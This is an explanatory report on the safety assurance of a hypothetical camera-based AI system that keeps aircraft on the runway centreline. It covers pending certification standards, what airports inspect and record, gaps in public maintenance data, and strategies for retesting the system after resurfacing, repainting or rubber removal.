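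In research for the FAA, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne AI and machine-learning systems with confidence, and *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing standards may not be adequate. The second paper works through a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to keep an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown, and assigns it the most demanding assurance level, which is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

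The report, which is not FAA policy, presents a safety argument with three parts: the developer has defined the right behaviour, the product behaves that way under foreseeable operating conditions, and anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. Resurfacing and rubber removal are plainly foreseeable, so a developer who followed this approach would have trouble justifying leaving them out. These changes are also hard for a camera to handle, because the aircraft rolls through the part of the runway with the most rubber.

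The industry standard that could fill in the details is late. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in late October, with a target of December 31, 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

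### What airports inspect and record

Under aircraft certification, a product is normally reassessed when it changes. Runway maintenance changes the airport but not the product, so somebody has to tell the developer about it. EASA includes airport operators among the parties affected by its AI rulemaking, but airports' existing duties were designed to serve pilots.

Part 139 of the US aviation regulations, which covers airports with airline service, requires operators to keep markings clearly visible and to clean, repair or replace faded ones. It also requires them to remove rubber deposits promptly and to inspect the airport daily, and again when unusual conditions such as construction could affect safety. They must keep the inspection records for at least 12 months. Airports that take federal grants for pavement must keep records of pavement inspections and maintenance for at least five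 years.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets international aviation standards. Its Annex 14 requires larger airports to inspect runways and taxiways at least twice a day and smaller airports at least once. Its colour limits for markings apply only to fresh paint, with a note that colours change over time and need renewal.

An inspector may therefore look at a marking hundreds of times a year and record only that it was acceptable. "Clearly visible" is a judgement by a person standing or driving nearby, and a developer can't tell from it whether the contrast was 0.3 or 0.6.

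Public data contain even less.

| Change | What public data may reveal | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Resurfacing | Closure dates, surface material, grooving | Age and brightness of the surface |
| Repainting | Closure dates; in the US, markings rated good, fair or poor | Which markings the crew repainted |
| Rubber removal | Closure dates | How much rubber came off |
| Patching | Closure dates | Size and position of the patches |

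The surface material listed in a database may not reveal that a runway has been resurfaced, because an airport that lays new asphalt over old can correctly publish the same material before and after. A system that monitored the database for changes would detect a switch from concrete to asphalt but miss the more common job of laying asphalt over asphalt.

Notices to pilots are a better source, since a closure for paving normally produces one. They are less reliable for paint. Under ICAO's Annex 15, authorities should not issue a notice for runway marking work when aircraft can safely use another runway or the painting crew can move its equipment away as necessary, so a developer who relied on notices would miss some repainting. Maintenance contracts and the airport's work logs would be more complete, if the airport agreed to share them.

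### When to test again

A developer could retest on fixed dates, after each maintenance job, or when the runway's measured appearance leaves the range already tested. In a hypothetical example, an old asphalt runway passes a test in January, and the airport then carries out four maintenance jobs on it. Earlier tests covered paint contrasts from 0.29 to 0.65 and contrasts between pavement and grass from 0.10 to 0.40.

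| Month | Work | Yearly test | Test after each job | Test when contrast leaves the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Rubber removal | No | Yes | No |
| May | Repainting | No | Yes | No |
| July | Resurfacing | No | Yes | Yes |
| August | Grooving | No | Yes | No, if July's test covered the new contrasts |
| January | None | Yes | No | No |

The yearly test leaves the new surface untested for six months, which is also the average delay for work that happens at a random time of year. Monthly tests would cut the average delay to two weeks, but most would be done on a runway that had barely changed. Still, testing on fixed dates requires no information from the airport, and it eventually catches gradual fading and unreported work.

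Testing after each maintenance job is prompt but can be wasteful. Under the FAA's suggested intervals, a busy runway could need eight rubber removals a year if crews treat the ends separately. If each removal required 300 test approaches, the developer would need 2,400 a year for rubber removal alone. Gradual change would also never trigger a test.

The most direct way to judge whether a validation result still holds is to measure the runway's appearance after the work, because the camera responds to the surface itself. In the example, fresh paint on old asphalt has a contrast of about 0.63 with the pavement, which is inside the tested range. Resurfacing raises that contrast to 0.78 and changes the pavement's contrast with the grass to −0.05, and both values are outside the tested range. The developer would need to check the two values together as well as separately, since each could be within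 its tested range even if the combination had not been tested.

Haze lowers contrast, so a measurement from a single hazy landing could make the new surface seem familiar. Several clear-weather landings would give a more reliable figure. Measuring contrast also wouldn't reveal shifted markings or a misleading joint between strips of asphalt. The aircraft's camera can measure the new surface only during an approach, so the first approach has to be made without a measurement.

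Combining the triggers would cover these weaknesses fairly easily. After a notice or work log entry, the operator would check the surveyed coordinates and let the system record the first few approaches while pilots land without its guidance. If the runway's appearance fell within the tested range, ten approaches without a miss would reasonably confirm the earlier result on similar surfaces, although on their own they are weak evidence and only rule out a miss rate above 26%. If the appearance fell outside that range, the operator would keep the guidance off at that runway until a fuller test was complete, which would take about 300 approaches to rule out a miss rate above 1%. A yearly check would catch changes that the notices and measurements had missed.
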